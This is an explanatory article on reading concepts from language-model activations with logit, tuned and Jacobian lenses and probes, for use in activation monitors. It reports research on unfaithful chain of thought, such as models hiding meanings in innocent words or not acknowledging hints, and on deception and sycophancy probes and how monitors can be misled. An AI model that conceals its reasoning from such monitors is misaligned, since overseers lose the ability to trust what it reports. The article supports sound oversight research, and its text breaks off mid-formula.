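# Reading concepts from a language model's residual stream as it reasons, and using the readings to monitor its behaviour

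## The residual stream and what it means to read a concept from it

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it does billions of multiplications and additions, and the intermediate results are long lists of numbers that users never see. Researchers have developed several methods for translating those lists into named concepts, such as "fake", "French" or "this is a test", while the model is still writing. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a branch called concept-based interpretability, in which a researcher proposes a concept and then looks for something inside the network that corresponds to it. The paper includes monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning among its goals for the field.

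Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action, and much of the interest in reading concepts concerns these models. This written reasoning, also known as the chain of thought, is useful to an overseer because anyone can read it, but it can leave things out. Reading the model's internal numbers might reveal some of what is missing, but we need to know what those numbers are to judge whether it does.

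### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the text "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". The model looks up the vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for "is" in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at this position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory, with one vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

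Each layer makes two additions. In simplified form, the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* are these:

```
x_mid = x_old + Attention(streams at this and all earlier positions)
x_new = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)
```

Only attention lets one position use information from another. Each of several attention heads assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of their streams, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. This is how information about "France" can reach the stream at "is". The feedforward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's original length.

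After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Here it will probably draw "Paris". The program then appends the token to the text and repeats the process at the next position.

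Each step receives the token sampled at the previous step and, through attention, information from the residual streams at earlier positions. A model can therefore carry forward information that is in its internal vectors but not in anything it writes. Researchers call this information unverbalised.

An activation is the value of an internal vector at one layer and one token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If that model wrote 40,000 tokens of reasoning, it would produce 1.28 million residual-stream activations, or about 5.2 billion numbers. At the first layer, the stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, and at the last it encodes the model's prediction of the next token. Most attempts to read concepts use the layers in between, which hold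 the results of the model's computation.

### Concepts as directions

A single number in the residual stream usually means nothing by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One could scramble the whole stream with an invertible transformation and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though the individual numbers were all different. So researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. The Jacobian lens, for instance, assigns one direction to every token in the vocabulary.

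Suppose the stream had only two numbers. Let the direction for "this is a test" be (1, 0) and the direction for "this is in French" be (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. A text with "test" at strength 2 and "French" at strength 1 gives the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

A concept's score is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The score for "test" is 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.6. The right answer was 2, and the extra 0.6 is interference from "French", because the two directions are not at right angles.

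Scoring along (1, −0.75) instead removes the error. This direction is perpendicular to the "French" direction, so the score is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same point with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Concept directions may overlap, provided that the direction used to read one concept is close to perpendicular to the directions of all the others. The direction along which a model stores a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for reading it.

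If a third concept is added to the same plane and does not lie along one of the existing directions, no usable reading direction is perpendicular to both of the others, so some interference is unavoidable. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of dimensions and, presumably, far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that they store more concepts than they have dimensions and tolerate the interference. This is a reasonable tradeoff if few concepts are active at any one time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing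 in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

In theory, a layer has room for many concepts. Garg and colleagues proved that the width needed for dot products to recover every concept grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, but nearly with the square of the number active at once. Doubling the width therefore roughly squares how many concepts fit, while doubling how many are active together requires about four times the width. Non-linear methods of reading need much less width, so a low dot-product score does not prove that a concept is absent. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case where two rarely active features are stored in one dimension, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative. A simple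 non-linear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half the variation in either.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, on which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute. The choice of concept also matters. In a model that earlier researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead distinguished the current player's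 stones from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear concept should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Few casual claims do this, but the recommendation seems right.

### Present, used and acted on

A high score for "this is a test" could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. The information may be present, meaning that some decoder can recover it from the activation more accurately than by guessing without the activation. The model may use the information, meaning that changing that part of the activation changes the output in the corresponding way. Or the model may act on it, so that the score predicts the model's later behaviour.

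At first, most concept readings show only that information about a concept is present in the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one concept or outcome, and a probe can succeed using information that plays no part in the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

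Removing 16 of the features that both rankings shared flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, though it changed the probe's score far more, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and measured the effect on the other half. Removing the shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False regardless of whether the statement was true, so removal did not make the model honest.

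The residual stream can also contain the right information when the model answers wrongly. In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from competing candidates. When it picked wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

A model can also use a concept without acting on it. For example, it may need the concept "poison" to refuse a request for a poison recipe. And a reading can predict behaviour even if the model doesn't use the concept, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Prediction may be enough for an alarm, but a predictor that plays no part in producing the behaviour is liable to fail when circumstances change. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading a concept and steering with it (adding its direction to the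 activations to see whether behaviour shifts) as a stricter test together than either is alone. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) cites studies in which activations predicted wrong answers, hallucinations and deception before the model had produced any text.

### Written reasoning and the two kinds of monitor

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they test it through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts a method in which a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning on one question, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the reasoning is faithful, it should help the predictor guess correctly. The paper measures monitorability separately. An experimenter introduces something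 that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning has to detect the influence.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several reasons a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may justify its answer after the fact, write text that helps its computation without describing it, or hide a private meaning in innocent-looking words. The paper also finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) documents models that follow a misleading hint and never acknowledge its influence in their text.

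A text monitor uses only the text that the model reads and writes, while an activation monitor uses concept readings from the model's activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) recounts how developers and researchers have tried activation monitors against misuse, deception and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines an ideal activation monitor as one that has both the text and the internal state. Such a monitor could never do worse than an ideal text monitor, because it could ignore the internal state. A real activation monitor may do worse, since it may be a tiny classifier compared against a text monitor that is a capable language model.

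*Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the complete input to a deterministic model determines its activations, so the activations contain no information that was not already in the input. They offer information that the model has already worked out and arranged in a form that a simple classifier may be able to read. A good enough text monitor might work out the same information, so comparing the classifier with a weak text monitor proves rather little.

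Researchers often compare monitors by their recall, false-positive rate and AUROC. Suppose a monitor gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three bad episodes and 0.6 and 0.2 to two harmless ones, and raises an alarm above 0.5. It catches two of the three bad episodes, so its recall is 67%. It also flags one of the two harmless episodes, so its false-positive rate is 50%. A different threshold could change both numbers. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad episode above a random harmless one. Here the bad episode has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect monitor would get 100%.

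AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is when bad behaviour is rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches nine of them and raises about 100 false alarms. Two monitors with the same AUROC may also have quite different recall at false-positive rates low enough for practical use.

The central question is whether activations contain warnings of behaviour that are missing from the text. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of unauthorised actions by AI agents, splits this into whether readings from activations beat the monitor a developer actually deploys and whether they add anything to the strongest text monitor available. If they beat the deployed monitor but add nothing to the strongest one, the developer may just need a better text monitor.

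## Reading concepts as words from the model's vocabulary

A transformer uses its unembedding matrix to turn activations into words. The matrix normally acts on the final residual stream, but researchers can also apply it to the stream at earlier layers. A lens is a fixed map that does this, and some versions adjust the activation first. A lens scores every token at once, so researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance or label examples.

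### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simplest version. It takes the residual stream h at some layer and applies the model's last steps to it:

```
logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))
```

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before unembedding. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the result as the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Since each layer only adds to the stream, this is a fair approximation when few layers remain.

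The logit lens works poorly in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to use directions that match the unembedding matrix W_U. An early layer could represent "spider" strongly, but along a direction that W_U associates with an unrelated word, and the logit lens would then give that word.

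Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It uses a trained translator at each layer, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, called a bias, before the unembedding step. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes how the translator starts out changing nothing and is then trained to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

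This objective rewards the translator for predicting the model's answer, whether or not the activation contains the answer yet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested the tuned lens on a prompt whose answer was "red", which the model had to reach by first working out "Mars". The lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards (the paper numbers layers by percentage of the network's depth), and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers the trained matrix had almost no effect, and the lens's advantage in predicting the output came from the bias, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the activation.

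This may not matter for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check and found no sign that the choice significantly affected its results. But a lens that mostly shows the model's final answer is of little use for learning what the model worked out along the way.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding step, but they calculate the matrix from how slight changes to an activation affect the model's outputs, instead of training it to predict the output.

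A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the final stream per unit of change in component j of the stream at layer ℓ and position t.

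The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt and from position to position, because the layers are non-linear. The lens uses the average:

```
J_ℓ = average, over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t, of  ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))
```

The average covers all source positions t, all positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Gurnee and colleagues drew the prompts from text resembling the model's pretraining data. If J were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula would give the logit lens.

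For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, J has about 16.8 million entries at each layer. For each prompt used to compute J, every number in the final stream requires one backward pass (the procedure that calculates gradients in training). This takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once per model. Each later reading needs just one extra matrix multiplication.

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effects in a particular context. Suppose that nudging an activation in a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of three prompts. The nudge also raises "eight" by 2 in a question about legs, "fear" by 2 in a story about a phobia, and "silk" by 2 in an article about textiles, so "spider" comes second in each prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, "spider" still rises by 1, while "eight", "fear" and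 "silk" each rise by only 0.67, so "spider" comes first and is correctly identified as the word the direction generally makes the model say.

Gurnee and colleagues got fairly similar results when they held the attention weights fixed, counted only the effect on the current token or only the effects on later ones, or took medians instead of means. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used most, they measured effects at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both older lenses, and more prompts improved it modestly.

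The averaged matrix is still a linear approximation of nonlinear layers, so it can be wrong about any particular prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approximation mathematically, interpreting the readout as an expectation over what the model may output later and separating it into short-range predictions and a sparse set of concepts. A word can therefore rank highly because the model is about to write it, even if the word is not a hidden step in any reasoning.

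### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three words. At a middle layer, the activation is h = (0, 2), and J swaps the two coordinates, so Jh = (2, 0). The logit lens scores each word by the dot product of its vector in W_U with h, and the J-lens uses Jh in place of h.

| Word | Vector in W_U | Logit-lens score | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
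| eight | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| web | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

The logit lens ranks "eight" first and the J-lens ranks "spider" first. Here, normalisation doesn't change either ranking, because it divides all three scores by the same number. If that number is the root mean square of the activation's entries (√2 here), softmax with either lens gives 58% to the top word, 28% to "web" and 14% to the remaining word.

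At this layer the model stores "spider" in the second coordinate, and later layers move it to the first. The logit lens doesn't account for this move, so it reads "eight" instead. This mistake would be hard to notice in practice, because "eight" is a sensible word to find in a prompt about spiders.

We can also multiply each word's vector, rather than the activation, by J. This gives (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "eight" and (0.5, 0.5) for "web". These are the J-lens vectors, one concept direction per token. Their dot products with h give the same scores as in the table.

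### Three ways to take a reading, and the J-space

Researchers usually read an activation by sorting the vocabulary by score and looking at the top 10 or 25 tokens. They don't have to guess beforehand what the activation contains, but someone has to interpret the ranked list.

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can score one word by taking the dot product or cosine similarity of the activation h with that word's J-lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that, in the full formula, a word's score before softmax is the dot product of h with a fixed vector for the word, divided by the overall size of Jh. All the words at one position share this divisor, so it doesn't affect their order. The divisor does differ between positions, so comparing a word's raw dot products across a transcript is not quite the same as comparing its lens scores.

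Sparse decomposition gives an inventory of the active concepts. It approximates the activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few J-lens vectors, each with a non-negative weight. In the example, "web" scored 1 only because its vector overlaps with the "spider" vector. Twice the "spider" vector is (0, 2), which equals h, so "web" gets no weight. In a real vocabulary, where one concept may have many related words and spellings, the decomposition is typically less repetitive than the ranked list. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most k = 25 vectors.

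The J-space is the set of activations that such a sum can reproduce exactly. If k is 1 in the example, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one along each J-lens vector. The activation (1, 3) is not on any of these rays, and the nearest point that is on one is (0, 3), on the "spider" ray. So (0, 3) is the activation's J-space component, and (1, 0) is the remainder.

With 25 vectors, each ray becomes a 25-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of an enormous number of these cones. The limit on k is essential because a model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so an unrestricted combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation.

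The figure of 25 has some empirical basis. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding J-lens vectors to the decomposition until the next one improved it by less than a random direction would. The median number of vectors at that point was close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the residual stream's content is therefore outside the J-space, and much of it appears to be grammar and bookkeeping. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that the J-space patterns affect performance on some reasoning tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations. The evidence for this comes largely from experiments that swap one concept for another.

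Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma, counting a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After the model had read only "shark", the readout already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A word in a readout may therefore be only part of a broader topic, so an alarm based on the word "fraud" should probably also take into account the other words in the readout.

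### Following a calculation through the layers

Arithmetic is a convenient check on the J-lens because we know which steps the model needs and in what order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The steps are 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49. None of the three results appears in the prompt, and the model writes only the last.

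At the final token of the prompt, they tracked the rank of each number from layer to layer:

- Through roughly the first third of the network, 21, 42 and 49 are all absent from the top of the list.
- In the early part of the middle layers, all three climb together.
- Around layer 71 they separate, and 21 is the first to reach rank 1.
- About eight layers later, 42 reaches rank 1.
- In the final layers, 49 reaches rank 1.

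The numbers reach rank 1 in the order of the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues also ran patching experiments, which replace activations to see which ones affect the answer, and found effects at the same depths. But 42 and 49 were both rising before 21 reached rank 1, so a moderately high rank doesn't show that the model has completed a step. The order is clear only at rank 1, and we recognise it because we could do the sum ourselves.

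The hidden calculation can be unrelated to the text the model is writing. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word.

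When the prompt gave no such instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. But on this sort of task, just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the readout on most trials, and explicitly telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. So a reading of "poison" on a prompt that contains the word is weak evidence that the model is planning anything with poison.

### How the lenses compare

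Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The sets covered two-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhyme planning and typos. A lens counted as finding the concept if it ranked the right word among its top k at any layer, and its overall score combined the results for a range of values of k.

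The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. At the positions tested in those two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the model's output gave no useful reading.

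The difference between the J-lens and the logit lens depends largely on depth. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the J-lens finds intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. On the prompt about Mars, its top word went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The two lenses increasingly agree after layer 62, and in the last few layers all three lenses converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful, which seems fair given that it requires no fitting.

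The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token from an intermediate layer. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the J-lens is meant to reveal the model's intermediate work. Checking whether a J-lens reading is right therefore requires prompts with known intermediate steps, or experiments that change the activation, because agreement with the output is no guide.

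On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either older lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely useless for interventions. This seems too strong, since removing their directions still had about half the effect of removing the J-lens direction.

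The six sets are also an easier test for a lens than an audit would be. All the target concepts are single tokens, the experimenters know what they are looking for, and a hit at any layer counts. Taking the top ten words from each of 25 layers gives up to 250 entries per token position, and an auditor with no particular concept in mind has to decide which of them matter.

### Reproductions on open models

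Outsiders can't inspect the activations of Claude models, so tests on open models are important. Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, has fitted J-lenses for dozens of open models.

*J-Space* used a J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The lens was fitted on 616 passages from WikiText, a public dataset, so others can repeat the procedure. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers gave continuations such as "been" and "not", while "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The animal, which the prompt doesn't name, therefore appeared about five layers earlier with the J-lens. This fits the pattern in Claude,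 though it was just one prompt.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to three models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. One model, prompted to write while keeping a concept in mind without naming it, described a boot striking a sphere. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens produced fragments of punctuation at the same point, with probabilities around 0.001.

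In Huginn-0125, another of the three models, the logit lens by contrast already picked up the right word throughout the network, though weakly, and the J-lens made the reading stronger. The middle layers of this model apparently use directions close to those of the output, so the J-lens has less to correct. How much the J-lens improves on the logit lens may therefore depend a good deal on the model. These examples are illustrations; each is a high-probability reading chosen to show its model's typical pattern.

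### Where readings are unreliable

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues found that coherent concepts appear from about layer 38 to layer 92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call this band the workspace, after a theory of how information becomes available to conscious thought in the human brain, though they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Within the band, readings concentrate on a few words, and the same words tend to stay from one token to the next. After the band, the lens mainly predicts the next token.

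The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the J-lens may fail to read what is there. The averaged Jacobian spans more layers when it starts from an early one, and the J-lens vectors there occupy only a small part of the residual stream, which makes them hard to tell apart.

One experiment suggests that the model itself changes at about layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of two countries. As they changed the weights, the activation in the early layers shifted gradually. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The experiment didn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have created the boundary, but a better lens might still find words in the earlier layers.

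The band may also differ between models, and Gurnee and colleagues note that its edges are more gradual in some. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) fits a J-lens to a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and uses layers from the same 38–92% range. Fixing the range in advance prevents the experimenters from picking whichever layers give the best result, but they must then assume that a range measured in one Claude model suits another model.

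Even inside the band, some of the top tokens make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens. The readings also don't show how concepts are related, so a list containing "user", "deceive" and "assistant" wouldn't show who was deceiving whom. The model may also be using a concept whose word doesn't appear in the list, since some tasks bypass the J-space.

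### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only identify concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to combine. This is a serious limitation for monitoring because the concept of interest may well be a phrase. Calculating a gradient for a word of several tokens is awkward because the second token's probability is defined only after the model has produced the first.

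Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear. The researchers run the model on the passages, average the activations at the final position to get μ_w, and compute the word's direction as

```
t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)
```

where μ is the mean activation over all the passages and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how activations vary. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Under idealised assumptions, the result approximates the gradient that the J-lens would use.

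The researchers tested both lenses on 126 multi-step prompts whose hidden concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts and much worse on longer ones, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A few words also appear near the top of its readings on transcripts where they seem irrelevant, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Adding a word to the template lens takes a few hundred runs of the model.

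The oracle lens does not need a fixed vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to convert phrases into template vectors, and another to propose phrases whose vectors approximately sum to a given activation. On a prompt in which a user reports taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the proposed phrases included "this dosage be toxic and", which is much easier to interpret than a list of separate words. The phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling similar to the template lens's. But the method requires training two additional models, so it lacks the simplicity that makes the J-lens attractive.

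## Concept directions from labelled examples and from sparse autoencoders

The basic lenses can only find concepts that match a token in the model's vocabulary, and no token stands for "the assistant is agreeing with a false claim to please the user". To detect a concept like this, researchers can collect texts that contain it and texts that don't, run the model on both, and compare the activations. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled text. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can label examples of it, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they have to work out what the directions mean after training.

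### Two ways to compute a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means:

```
d = μ₊ − μ₋
score(h) = d · h
```

Here μ₊ is the average activation over texts with the concept, μ₋ is the average over texts without it, and h is the activation to be scored. The method takes no training. If the texts come in pairs that differ only in the concept, the subtraction cancels what the paired texts have in common, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

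Logistic regression instead searches for the direction w and constant b that best separate the two groups:

```
p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))
loss = −Σ [ y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ] + λ‖w‖²
```

The label y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and p(h) is the estimated probability that the concept is present. After training, w is the concept direction. The last term of the loss, called regularisation, keeps the weights small. An activation has thousands of entries and a training set may have only a few hundred examples, so many directions separate the examples perfectly, and most of them would work badly on new text.

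The two methods can give different results. In the earlier example, the direction for "this is a test" was (1, 0) and the direction for "this is in French" was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we have four texts, with "test" at strength 1 and "French" at strength 2 wherever they are present.

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| French only | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 0 |
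| Test only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Test and French | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 1 |

The two texts with "test" average (1.6, 0.8) and the other two average (0.6, 0.8), so the difference of means is (1, 0). The model stores the concept along exactly this direction, but the French text that isn't a test scores higher on it than the test that isn't in French. Logistic regression with light regularisation finds a direction close to a multiple of (1, −0.75), on which French has no effect on the score and the two groups separate perfectly.

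This may be why earlier studies, taken together, suggest that logistic regression is better for detecting a concept and the difference of means is better for steering with it. Bajwa and Poesio tested this pattern on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but not for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The best detector of sycophancy was a difference of means taken at the last token. Logistic regression is a sensible default for a monitor, but the difference of means takes so little computation that it is worth trying too.

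### Choosing the text, the tokens and the layer

The training texts largely determine what a direction detects. If all the tests in the example had been in French and all the other texts in English, either method would have produced a direction that partly detected French. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data illustrates one precaution. In 29% of the replies labelled as not sycophantic, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that only detects agreement gets these replies wrong. But they didn't measure how well their probes separate honest agreement from sycophantic agreement, so some of the probes' success may still come from detecting agreement alone.

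A researcher also has to decide which tokens to use. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of the same direction, using the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. The right choice depends on where the evidence is. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mostly in the final word, and last-token probes did well. On real conversations labelled as high or low stakes, where the evidence may be anywhere, last-token probes had an AUROC of about 69%, compared with 77% for the best probe that used every token.

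To choose a layer, researchers often train a probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that the model needs more layers to compute more complex concepts.

The best score can be misleading if the training data contains superficial cues to the labels. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model exceeded 98% AUROC within the first 15–20% of the layers. A model is unlikely to have computed much about deception so early, so the probes may have been detecting the wording of the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers therefore excluded the first 30% of layers from the selection. Every remaining layer scored above 99.6%, which left little reason to prefer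 one over another.

### Recursive Feature Machines

The difference of means and logistic regression both assume that more of a concept means a higher score along one direction. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) avoids this assumption by fitting a non-linear predictor to the labelled activations. It then finds the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of work that appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

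The predictor is a kernel machine, which scores a new activation z by its similarity to the training activations x₁, x₂ and so on:

```
K_M(x, z) = exp( −√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L )
f(z) = Σ αᵢ K_M(z, xᵢ)
M_new = average over i of  ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ
```

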